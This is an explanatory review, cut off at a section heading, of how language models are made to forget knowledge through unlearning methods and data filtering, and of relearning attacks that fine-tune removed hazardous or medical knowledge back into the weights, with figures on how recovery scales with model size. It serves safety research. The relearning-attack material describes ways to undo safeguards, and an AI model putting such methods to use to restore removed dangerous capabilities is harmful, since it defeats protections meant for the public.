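# How fast removed knowledge returns in language models of different sizes and generations

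## How knowledge is removed from a language model and how its return is measured

Knowledge removal means trying to make a language model unable to supply chosen knowledge while leaving its other abilities intact. The usual targets are information that would help someone build a weapon or break into computers, private details about individuals, and the text of copyrighted books. Developers can change a model after training it or keep the material out of the training text. Either way, the removal does little good if anyone with a copy of the model can restore the knowledge by training it a little more. Researchers disagree about how much extra training that takes and whether the amount rises or falls as models grow.

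### Training, tokens and loss

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Numbers called parameters, or weights, determine the function's behaviour, and a small modern model has several billion of them.

Pretraining sets a model's parameters by running it through a huge collection of text and, at each token, comparing its prediction with the token that actually comes next. The loss measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Gradient descent then adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The model learns to complete "The World Health Organization was founded in" with the right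 year because doing so lowers the loss, not because anyone entered that fact. The fact ends up somewhere in the parameters, in a form that nobody can simply look up and delete.

Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Outsiders can also use it if the weights are public or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

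Larger models need more training text to make good use of their parameters, so compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. That is 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 160 billion for one with 8 billion. With this method, a larger model is therefore trained on more text about whatever its developer later wants to remove.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The developer assembles a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and usually a retain set, on which performance should not change. Ideally, the resulting model would behave like one trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining from scratch takes too much compute, so practical methods fine-tune the existing model on the sum of a forget loss, which damages performance on the forget set, and a retain loss, which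 protects the model's other abilities.

The simplest forget loss comes from gradient ascent. Pretraining lowered the loss on a text, so the developer runs the same algorithm in reverse on the forget set and raises it. Written as a quantity to minimise:

gradient-ascent loss = average over the forget set of log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the text y after the prompt x. Log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, which is a problem for gradient ascent. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent alone to erase invented author biographies. The model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. They attribute this collapse to updates that stay about as large even after the model has stopped predicting a text.

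Their remedy, negative preference optimisation or NPO, borrows from methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse answer, which is the text to forget:

NPO loss = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for the same text, and β is a positive setting. Differentiating this loss gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r/(1 + r), where r = (p/p₀)^β. At the start, p equals p₀ and the multiplier is 1. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 when the probability is a tenth of its original value and about 0.02 when it is a hundredth, so the update shrinks for text the model no longer produces. On the same biographies, NPO gave usable results when forgetting half of the data, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

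Both losses work on the model's output probabilities. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on its internal state. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with WMDP, a test of 4,157 four-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, computer security and chemistry. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. RMU scrambles the activations on forget text:

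1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and choose one layer at which to intervene.
2. Draw a random direction u once and hold it fixed. Multiply it by a constant c to get a long vector with no meaning to the model.
3. Run forget text through the model and compute the forget loss, which is the average squared distance between the activations at the chosen layer and c·u. For biosecurity, Li and colleagues used the research papers from which the test questions came.
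4. Run harmless text through both copies and compute the retain loss, which is the average squared distance between their activations. Wikipedia text served here, because text too close to the forget set tended to teach the knowledge back.
5. Minimise forget loss + α × retain loss, where α sets the balance. Update only the chosen layer and the two before it, and repeat.

The later layers then receive activations they can't process normally. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue from theory that this makes the model less confident in its next token, and that its answers come out wrong or nonsensical as a result.

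Judged by test scores alone, RMU worked very well. On the biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, the open model Zephyr-7B (7 billion parameters) fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and Yi-34B (34 billion) fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. On MMLU, a broad academic exam, the two models lost 1 and 2 points, although Zephyr's knowledge of ordinary virology suffered badly. The models ended up with nearly the same biosecurity score despite an almost fivefold difference in size, so a test given straight after unlearning can't show which model's knowledge would take longer to restore. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the Qwen2.5 family, where forgetting scores after unlearning stayed roughly level across model sizes while the ability left on other data rose with size.

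### Data filtering

Data filtering means leaving chosen documents or tokens out of pretraining so that the model does not learn from them. In document filtering, the developer scores every document with a keyword list or a small classifier that recognises the unwanted subject, and discards those that score above a threshold. This is coarse because the developer must keep or discard a whole textbook even if only one page is dangerous.

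In token filtering, a classifier marks the individual tokens in a document that carry the unwanted knowledge. The developer can then cancel the loss on those tokens, so that the model still receives them as context but isn't trained to predict them, or replace them with a blank placeholder. The model trains on the rest of the document as usual. Classifying single tokens is harder than classifying whole documents, and the model still trains on any unwanted tokens the classifier misses.

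Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set filtering aside as impractical because it requires running pretraining again. That objection is fair for a finished model but weaker for a developer about to pretrain a new one. Li and colleagues raised a different worry, that users can restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning.

How easily removed knowledge returns may depend on what is left in the weights. A model whose training data was perfectly filtered never trained on that knowledge, whereas an unlearned model once learned it and may still retain most of it.

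### Measuring the return

Relearning is the standard way to test whether removed knowledge returns. It means fine-tuning the model on a small amount of data after removal. For example, researchers could fine-tune an unlearned Zephyr-7B this way and then check whether it answers biosecurity questions more accurately.

The tester first sets a recovery target. For an unlearned model, the natural choice is the score before unlearning, here 63.7%, or some fixed share of it. A filtered model has no earlier version to compare with, so its target usually comes from an unfiltered baseline, a model of the same size trained on all the data. The tester then fine-tunes the model on forget data and tests it at intervals. Recovery is measured by the amount of fine-tuning data used when the score first reaches the target. This amount can be counted in samples or tokens, and the unit has to be reported because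 it can change how models of different sizes compare.

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) used NPO to unlearn biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Fine-tuning the model for a single pass over 20, 40 or 60 samples from the forget set brought back harmful answers like those of the original model. Any such figure is an upper bound on the fine-tuning needed, since an attacker with better settings might have needed less.

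If a model recovers removed knowledge after little fine-tuning, that suggests the knowledge was still there, but Deeb and Roger point out that this result lacks a baseline. When a few hundred samples restore the score, the knowledge may have been there all along, or the fine-tuning may have taught it again. One way to separate these is to give the same data to a model that was never trained on the knowledge and see how much it learns. Another is to fine-tune on data that doesn't contain the answers, so that anything the model gets right must come from elsewhere.

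### How relearning became the standard test

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) unlearned the WMDP material from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, then fine-tuned each model on paragraphs of general knowledge that GPT wrote from public articles. The paragraphs covered the subjects of 15 test questions but didn't directly answer any question in the evaluation. A GPT-4 judge then graded free-form answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 originally, 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 3.69 to 2.41, then rose to 4.0. Both models ended slightly above their original scores, but this is not evidence of extra knowledge, because the judge graded how relevant an answer was, and fine-tuning can also make a model less reluctant to answer.

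In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b to memorise lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned the lists, and then fine-tuned the model on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to produce "Mark" again, though the fine-tuning text never contained it. After 17 relearning steps, it did so in every trial if the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, in 23% of trials if it had occurred three times, and in none if it had occurred once. When gibberish replaced the name lists, the model produced "Mark" in 9% of trials. The results suggest that unlearning had lowered the probability of each name without breaking the link between them, so restoring one restored the other.

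The attack weakened when unlearning had gone further, and on a model unlearned with RMU it brought back multiple-choice answers easily but not sentence completions.

Deeb and Roger made the test stricter. They count a fact as removed only if the unlearned model's weights would be the same if the fact had been different, for example if the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. To approximate this criterion, they collected facts that do not help predict one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and split them at random into two sets, T and V. They unlearned both sets from Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned the model on the 628 questions in T, and tested it on the 157 in V. Any accuracy on V above chance came from knowledge that had survived the unlearning.

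They report the result as a recovery rate, which is accuracy on V after this attack divided by the accuracy the original model reaches after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method they tried, including RMU and gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, at strengths that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. With RMU on the dates, accuracy after the attack stayed high even when unlearning lowered retain accuracy to 25%.

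The 88% is a ratio of raw scores on four-choice questions, so it counts points that guessing alone would earn. If the original model scores 60%, the unlearned model recovers to about 53%. Guessing gives 25%, so the unlearned model has regained 28 of the 35 points that reflect knowledge, or roughly 80%. By either measure, most of the information was still in the weights.

The results differed when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned random birthdays into the model, unlearned them and ran the same attack. RMU again failed, but the recovery rate for the other methods was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same attack, which confirms that T did not reveal the facts in V. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to erase, and warn that tests on such facts make unlearning look more robust than it is. They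 also concede that their attack could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

Their procedure has since become a common benchmark. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with the computer-security questions. The original model scored 57.6%. RMU cut this to 28.7%, and the attack brought it back to 54.6%. With their most resistant combination of methods, which steers unlearning away from the directions in which activations vary most, the model scored 31.6% after the same attack. So at a fixed model size, the unlearning method alone can change the score after an attack by more than 20 points.

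Most of this evidence comes from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Developers have since wanted to know whether a removal tested at that size would protect a model ten times larger, or one from the next generation, meaning a later release that differs in data and training recipe as well as size. One view is that larger models need less fine-tuning data to recover removed knowledge, so a test on a small model would overstate how well the removal protects a large one. Another is that larger models need more, which makes the removal harder for an attacker to undo. A third is that size is secondary, and the amount of data needed depends mainly on which method the developer used and whether it acted before or after the model learned the knowledge.

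## The view that larger models regain removed knowledge more cheaply

Removing a subject from a model leaves its knowledge of related subjects in place. A model that never trained on the name of Hungary's capital may still have learned a good deal about Hungary, Budapest and capitals in general, and it may need very few examples to connect them. Larger models usually learn more of this related knowledge, so on this view they need less data to regain what a developer removed.

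The idea goes back at least to 2021. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models of many sizes on 24 billion characters of ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. For each model they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without any pretraining. This amount, the effective data transferred or D_T, followed a simple formula as long as Python was scarce:

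D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

Here D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by about 2.4. Getting the same gain from data alone takes roughly 100 times as much Python, because D_F has the smaller exponent. A model pretrained on ordinary text is close to one with code filtered out, although nobody had removed Python from these models for safety. With plentiful Python, the advantage of pretraining disappeared, and the smallest pretrained models did worse than models trained only on Python, which Hernandez and colleagues call ossification.

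Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, make the most detailed case for this view. They argue that a model needs less training to recover removed knowledge as it improves on the rest of its training data, and that larger models benefit because they improve more on that data.

### Withholding a skill and tracking general progress

Chess is their clearest example. The models train to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, with one token per move. Marosi and Antal withheld one skill, responding to check. A player whose king is under attack can only move it to safety, capture the attacker or block its line. About 7% of positions involve a check.

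Target thinning, a form of token filtering, withheld the skill by canceling the loss on a chosen fraction of the skill's tokens. A chess model with all its in-check targets thinned still receives every reply to a check as input, but it is never trained to predict those replies, so it counts as a never-trained model for this skill.

Comparing such a model with a normal one requires a measure of each one's general chess ability. Marosi and Antal use background loss, the prediction error on held-out positions outside the thinned targets. In their chess models it fell from about 2.8 early in training to between 1.6 and 1.9 late in training. A loss of 2.8 means the model typically gives about 6% probability to the move actually played, and a loss of 1.85 means about 16%. Two models with the same background loss are equally good at the rest of chess, so any difference in how they answer checks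 comes from the withheld targets.

### The cost of bringing the skill back

Marosi and Antal express recovery cost relative to training from scratch and call it the acquisition cost. For chess they measured it as follows:

1. Train a source model with no in-check targets, and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Continue training from a checkpoint on new games, with the in-check targets back in the loss.
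3. Count the tokens until the model puts a total probability of 0.6 on legal moves when in check.
4. Divide by the tokens that a model of the same size, starting from random weights and training on every target, needs to reach 0.6.

The count covers all the chess tokens the model trains on after the return, most of which have nothing to do with check.

A quantity called surplus, measured in logits, best predicted how easily models regained removed knowledge. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.73 has a logit of about 1, and 0.88 has a logit of about 2.

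The surplus at a checkpoint is how far a normally trained model of the same size and background loss is past the recovery target, measured in logits. If that model puts a probability of 0.8 on legal moves and the target is 0.6, the logits are 1.39 and 0.41, so the surplus is about 1. The never-trained model may still score poorly at that checkpoint, because its surplus measures how far past the target it would be if nothing had been withheld.

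The table gives results from Marosi and Antal for three sizes of chess model, with three checkpoints each.

| Parameters | Tokens before the return | Background loss | Surplus (logits) | Acquisition cost (% of tokens from scratch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 77 million | 2.21 | 0.04 | 24 |
| 9.7 million | 145 million | 2.04 | 0.40 | 11 |
| 9.7 million | 619 million | 1.83 | 1.10 | 0.79 |
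| 24 million | 85 million | 2.17 | 0.15 | 11 |
| 24 million | 146 million | 1.96 | 0.66 | 3.5 |
| 24 million | 390 million | 1.74 | 1.37 | 0.66 |
| 64 million | 97 million | 2.21 | 0.06 | 11 |
| 64 million | 193 million | 1.88 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 64 million | 644 million | 1.62 | 1.97 | 0.25 |

Training from scratch took 93 to 118 million tokens across the three sizes, so the percentages are roughly proportional to token counts. Starting from their last checkpoints, the smallest model regained the skill with about 930,000 tokens and the largest with about 270,000, although the largest had trained on far fewer tokens per parameter.

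Marosi and Antal repeated the procedure on two other skills. In web text they withheld subject–verb agreement, the choice between forms such as "is" and "are". In SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters, they withheld the digits that mark where a ring of atoms closes. Across 312 runs, from models of 9.7 million to 431 million parameters, the cost followed

acquisition cost ≈ A × 10^(−b × surplus)

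A is the training needed for recovery at zero surplus, about 30% in chess, 24% in web text and 38% in SMILES. The rate b was 1.12, 0.91 and 0.59 in the same order, so each extra logit of surplus reduced the training needed by a factor of about 13 in chess, 8 in web text and 4 in SMILES. Marosi and Antal round the first two factors to ten. For a checkpoint with no surplus yet, they add the training it would have needed anyway to reach the point where a normal model meets the target.

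Surplus predicted how easily a removed skill would return much better than the skill's own score did. Among 207 runs whose source models still scored near the floor, surplus correctly ordered 85% of pairs within a domain, while the score correctly ordered 53%, barely better than chance.

The lowest relearning figures exclude 50 steps of training. Saved checkpoints contain the weights but not the optimiser's running averages of past updates, so the chess runs spent these steps rebuilding the averages before the in-check targets returned. Counting them raises the figures for the best checkpoints from 0.10–0.78% to 3.1–7.5%. The higher figures are a better guide to the compute an attacker would need, while the lower ones better reflect the amount of data on the removed skill, since the extra steps contained none.

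### Why so little data is enough

The chess models never trained on positions in check had learned most of what they needed from the other 93% of positions. At its last checkpoint, the 64-million-parameter model put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, so it was playing reasonable chess but ignoring the attack. When there was more than one legal reply, the one it rated most probable was the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a normal model and 30% for a random choice.

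Replies to check still appeared as context in these models' training data, so Marosi and Antal trained others only on games without checks, the equivalent of perfect document filtering. The results were similar. At the first check of an unseen game, the models trained without checks ranked the played move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for normal models.

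Once the targets were restored, the 64-million-parameter model's probability on legal moves rose from 0.44 to 0.73 within eight training steps, while its ranking of the legal replies barely changed. The model mostly learned from the new data that check rules out other moves. The pattern was similar for molecular strings, where one model's probability on the correct ring-closing digit started lower, at 0.0004, and rose to 0.36 after two steps.

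The weight change needed to restore the removed knowledge also seems to be small. Marosi and Antal took the change produced by returning the targets at one checkpoint and added it to later checkpoints of the same model, without any training. In the 64-million-parameter models, a change equal to 1.5% of the size of the weights raised the probability on legal moves to between 0.58 and 0.65 at every later checkpoint. It had no effect when added to a model from a different random starting point.

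### A control for faster learning in general

Even if all of this is true, the explanation is open to doubt. Perhaps a well-trained model learns anything faster, in which case we could infer nothing about the withheld skill from how little training it needs to return.

To test this, Marosi and Antal created a permuted rule by applying one fixed reshuffling of the move labels to every in-check target, so that wherever a given king move was correct, the model had to predict an unrelated move instead. The permuted rule is exactly as predictable as the true one, and learning either from scratch took the same number of tokens to within 6%. But from the same source checkpoints, the permuted rule took between 2.4 and 16 times as many tokens as the true rule. If the saving came only from faster learning in general, the two rules should have taken about the same number of tokens.

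The gap between the permuted and true rules widened with training. For the 9.7-million-parameter model in the table, learning the permuted rule took 1.6 times as many tokens as learning the true rule at the first checkpoint, 2.5 times at the second and 12.7 times at the third. Multiplying these ratios by the true rule's share of the tokens needed from scratch gives roughly 38%, 27% and 10% for the permuted rule, while the true rule needed less than 1% by the third checkpoint. So part of the saving is general, and a larger part is specific to the withheld skill. The control may understate the skill's share, because a model that has worked out the true escapes could use them to learn the permuted labels.

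The faster relearning also applied only to the kind of example in the new data. Marosi and Antal took a model trained on games without checks and trained it further on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90 for knight checks, but slipped from 0.39 to 0.35 in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. By contrast, Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on some facts brought back others. A model seems to gain a skill it never trained on only where the new data covers it, so an attacker would need examples of each part of the skill.

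### Returns in models of 7 billion parameters

Chess models with a few million parameters are very different from the models developers release, so Marosi and Antal trained 7-billion-parameter models on web text. In sentences that state a country's capital, they kept the city's name in the text but excluded it from the loss. They then restored the names to the loss at six checkpoints in each of two runs with different random seeds. They counted the knowledge as recovered when a model gave the correct capital a probability of 0.20 among 102 possible answers. This threshold is modest, but normal models reached only 0.33 and 0.39 by the end of training.

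From the last checkpoint, the two models reached the target with 30 million and 18 million tokens, or 1.8% and 1.1% of the more than 1.6 billion that a normal model needed from scratch. They needed 11% and 12% from the second-to-last checkpoint, and 15% and 22% from the third-to-last. Neither model reached the target within 592 million tokens from the three earliest checkpoints. This fits the relation, because a normal model with the same background loss had not reached 0.20 either. From the last checkpoint, learning a reshuffled list of capitals took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true list, but only 1.3 times as many from scratch, so the saving was again specific to the true answers.

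The other test removed a whole subject, the programming language Rust. Marosi and Antal filtered documents about Rust out of the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model until 3% of the material remained. At the same background loss, this model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time and an unfiltered model 76%. Marosi and Antal then continued training the filtered model on the unfiltered corpus. Half of the gap closed after 9.4 million tokens, 2.1% of the 450 million that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Rust makes up about 0.22% of the corpus, so only about 21,000 of those 9.4 million tokens were Rust. An attacker would presumably fine-tune on Rust alone and could need far fewer than 9.4 million tokens, although Marosi and Antal did not try this.

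The Rust result is less dramatic if we count the Rust that the filter missed. That 3% came to about 259,000 tokens, many more than the model needed after the return. With those tokens included, the filtered model used 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model to reach the same accuracy. Such leftovers also matter in chess, where models that had kept 3% of their in-check targets needed only a quarter as much training after the return as models that had kept none.

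The ability to write working code also took much longer to recover than the ability to predict Rust terms. On 212 programming tasks, the filtered model's code compiled 18% of the time when retraining began, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After 40 million tokens, the filtered model had closed three quarters of the gap in term accuracy, but after 126 million its compile rate was only 20%. That rate reached 37% after 500 million tokens, when the unfiltered model's was 41%. Judged by what a user could do with the model, recovery took closer to 13% of the original training than 2%.

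All of these models had also trained on only 3.4 to 3.9 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter and far short of the roughly 140 billion that compute-optimal training would use. If the same relation continues to hold, a fully trained model would need even less retraining to recover the removed knowledge, but no run at this size went far enough to check.

### How much of the effect comes from size

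The evidence for the tenfold saving per logit comes mostly from toy domains. Of the 312 runs, 224 used chess or SMILES, which have small vocabularies and exact rules, and the models trained only on games or molecules. Marosi and Antal also used two other toy domains, the board game Othello and sequences of nested brackets, but neither gave a usable rate. Othello models learned the withheld rule within about eight training steps almost regardless of surplus, and the bracket sequences were used only to study how long a skill is delayed. The remaining 88 runs used real web text, but the skill was grammatical. None of the 312 runs involved a fact about the world, so the only test of the relation on factual knowledge is the one on capitals, which has two runs and covers one type of fact.

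By contrast, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* that as pretraining advances, models draw on a narrower range of their stored knowledge and get worse at acquiring and retaining new knowledge. The two findings may be compatible because Marosi and Antal's withheld skills had plenty of related material in the training data. When they stopped chess models from training on related positions, where a careless move would expose the king, their estimate of what the rest of the games contributed to the skill fell by 63%, compared with 19% or 33% when they removed random positions. A completely new fact would have much less to build on. Still, even the permuted rule became easier to learn as the chess models improved, so the decline that Kim and colleagues describe doesn't show up there.

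The relation between surplus and the training needed to regain removed knowledge is also a finding about progress, and most of it would hold for a single model at different stages of training. Size matters mainly because larger models reach a lower background loss when developers give them proportionally more text. At equal surplus, size itself helped a little. Between 9.7 million and 431 million parameters, each tenfold increase in size reduced the training needed by a factor of 10^0.28, or slightly less than half. A quarter of a logit of surplus has about the same effect in chess. If the trend had continued to 7 billion parameters, relearning capitals should have taken about a quarter of the training predicted by the line fitted to the small models. It took between 0.28 and 1.45 times the predicted amount, so it is doubtful that the direct effect of size extends that far.

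The effect disappeared when whole subjects were removed. Marosi and Antal removed every document about astronomy, Rust or Chinese from the training data of models with 20 million to 300 million parameters, then continued training on the full corpus. To close half of the gap to an unfiltered model, 11 of the 12 models needed between 1.9% and 7.5% as many tokens on the subject as training from scratch had taken. This share showed no trend with size, and the 7-billion-parameter Rust model's 2.1% falls within the range they predicted from the smaller models.

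The recovery target probably explains much of the difference. In chess the target was a fixed probability of 0.6, which a better model passes by a wider margin. For whole subjects the target was halfway to the accuracy of an unfiltered model of the same size. That accuracy also rises with size, so a larger model has to improve more to reach the target, even though it learns faster. In astronomy the unfiltered model's accuracy rose from 32% at 20 million parameters to 46% at 300 million.

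Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover, and Marosi and Antal regard this as a consequence of their relation. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, expected the same result in models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters trained on protein sequences with viral proteins filtered out. Larger models did improve more with each fine-tuning step, but the filter had left them so much further behind unfiltered models of the same size that they needed more tokens than smaller ones to recover fully.

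## The view that removal holds better as models grow

In the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues tested, larger models learned faster during fine-tuning but had more to learn. The view that removal holds better as models grow is based on the second effect. An unfiltered model improves at every subject as it grows, while a model that never trained on one of those subjects improves at it much more slowly. Filtering therefore withholds more ability from a larger model, and an attacker has more to restore.

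The main evidence comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of the training text of models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, all with compute-optimal training. Medicine stands in for dangerous knowledge because models this small know too little about weapons for a test to detect a difference.

### Filtering medicine out of the training text

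Filtering individual tokens requires a label for each one, and nobody has a large collection of text labelled that way. Rathi and Radford produced the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They selected 600 features of an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, that responded to medical content. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features strongly, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one of them at all. Labelling the entire training corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a small classifier on it to label the rest.

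They compared document filtering, which used its own classifier, with two forms of token filtering, loss masking and token removal. Loss masking cancels the loss on medical tokens, and token removal also replaces those tokens with a blank placeholder.

Document filtering removed non-medical text and missed medical text. The classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so a good deal of medical text remained in documents about other subjects. In models of 521 million parameters, token filtering did less damage than document filtering to knowledge of biology, a related subject that Rathi and Radford wanted to keep, for the same damage to knowledge of medicine.

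At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, but they did about as well as the unfiltered baseline on questions in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also answered common health questions badly. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

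Rathi and Radford gave the exams only to the largest models because smaller ones did too badly even without a filter. All their results on the trend with size therefore come from the loss on medical text.

### How far behind a filtered model falls

Rathi and Radford express the gap as an effective compute slowdown, which is how many times more compute the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The calculation has four steps:

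1. Train unfiltered models of different sizes and plot their loss on medical text against their training compute, with both axes logarithmic. Fit a straight line, which means that loss = a × C^(−α), where C is compute and a and α are constants.
2. Train a filtered model with compute C_f and measure its loss on the same text.
3. Use the line to find C_b, the compute at which an unfiltered model would have that loss.
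4. Divide C_f by C_b.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models the slowdown was around 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. Under compute-optimal training, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, because a larger model trains on more tokens and uses more compute on each one. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, trained on less than half a billion tokens.

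The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million parameters. Compute increases by a factor of just under 900 from that model to the one with 1.8 billion, so the 7,000 figure seems to come from extending the line about eight times further than the data go. The appendix also lists a model with 13 million parameters, which would bring the figure within range, but Rathi and Radford mention using it only as a deliberately weak classifier and describe their comparison as starting at 61 million.

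Extending the line is risky because a small error in the loss causes a large error in the estimated compute. If α were 0.1, for example, a 10% error in the loss would change the estimate by a factor of 2.6, so it is safer to treat 7,000 as an order of magnitude. The document-filtering figure is more reliable because 330 million parameters falls between two sizes that were trained. The effect of token removal is large even without extrapolation, since the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model trained with about a nine-hundredth of its compute.

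The slowdown also grew with size for both document and token filtering, which is the central claim of this view. The reason is that the loss of filtered models fell more slowly as compute increased. If their loss follows its own line with a smaller exponent γ, the formula above gives

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − γ/α)

The slowdown rises with compute whenever γ is smaller than α. If γ were half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise the slowdown tenfold.

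Under this formula, a filtered model's slowdown can rise even as the model gets better at medicine with size, because the unfiltered models improve faster. A rising slowdown is reassuring if the worry is that a filtered model will match the best unfiltered ones, but less so if the worry is that it will become good enough to help someone do harm, which depends on its absolute ability.

Scale also made strict filters more practical in these experiments. A filter set to catch nearly all medical tokens also removes plenty of harmless text, which hurts the model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of loss masking in models of up to 521 million parameters and found that, with enough scale, stricter filters gave a better combination of poor medical prediction and good prediction elsewhere. Their explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all of the medical text but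 only some of the other text, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains.

The other advantage concerns refusals. Developers usually want a model to decline dangerous questions, but a model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise them. Small models trained with token filtering were worse than unfiltered models at telling medical tokens from others, but the difference shrank as models grew. After Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions, the one trained with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

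### What it takes to fine-tune the knowledge back in

The slowdown applies to a filtered model before anyone attacks it. An attacker only needs to fine-tune a model that already handles language and neighbouring subjects well. The results on how much data that takes are much less favourable to the view that removal holds better as models grow.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until its loss matched that of the unfiltered baseline of the same size. They tried several learning rates and kept the one that reached this loss in the fewest steps. For comparison, they used RMU to unlearn medicine, with PubMed papers as the forget set and old books from Project Gutenberg as the retain set, and ran the same fine-tuning attack.

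With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining compute, to regain the removed knowledge, as Marosi and Antal would expect. But a smaller share of a much larger pretraining run can still be more tokens, so this result doesn't settle whether removal holds better as models grow.

RMU weakened fastest as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model to recover the removed knowledge. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the view, that the advantage of filtering over unlearning grows with model size, even though both weaken when the fine-tuning needed for recovery is measured as a share of pretraining.

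Part of that growing advantage might come from how Rathi and Radford applied RMU. They used the same strength, learning rate and number of steps for every model, and settings that work for a small model may not suit one that is 30 times larger.

A model's loss right after removal was a poor predictor of how fast that loss fell during fine-tuning. At the start of the attack, the RMU model had a loss of 10.73 on medical text, about three times that of the model with token removal. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.5, so the RMU model was hardly better than chance. But its loss fell steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps, while the losses of the filtered models fell gradually.

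The slowdown is also a poor guide to how much fine-tuning an attacker needs. Measured by slowdown, token removal was more than 200 times as effective as document filtering (7,000 against 30), but the fine-tuning attack required only about 9 times as many tokens after token removal as after document filtering (13 against 1.5). Token removal is still clearly better, but a developer who relied on the slowdown would greatly overestimate how hard it is to undo.

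These figures also measure only the training needed to match the baseline's loss. The Rust model that Marosi and Antal retrained could predict Rust terms long before it could write code that compiled, so a model that has recovered its loss on PubMed papers may still be bad at medicine. If so, the fine-tuning results understate how much training an attacker needs, though nothing suggests that they understate it more for larger models.

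Rathi and Radford doubt the trend will continue forever. They suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get past the filter, or from a few examples in its prompt. Filtering would then become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. They call for experiments above 7 billion parameters, roughly four times the size of their largest model.

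### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

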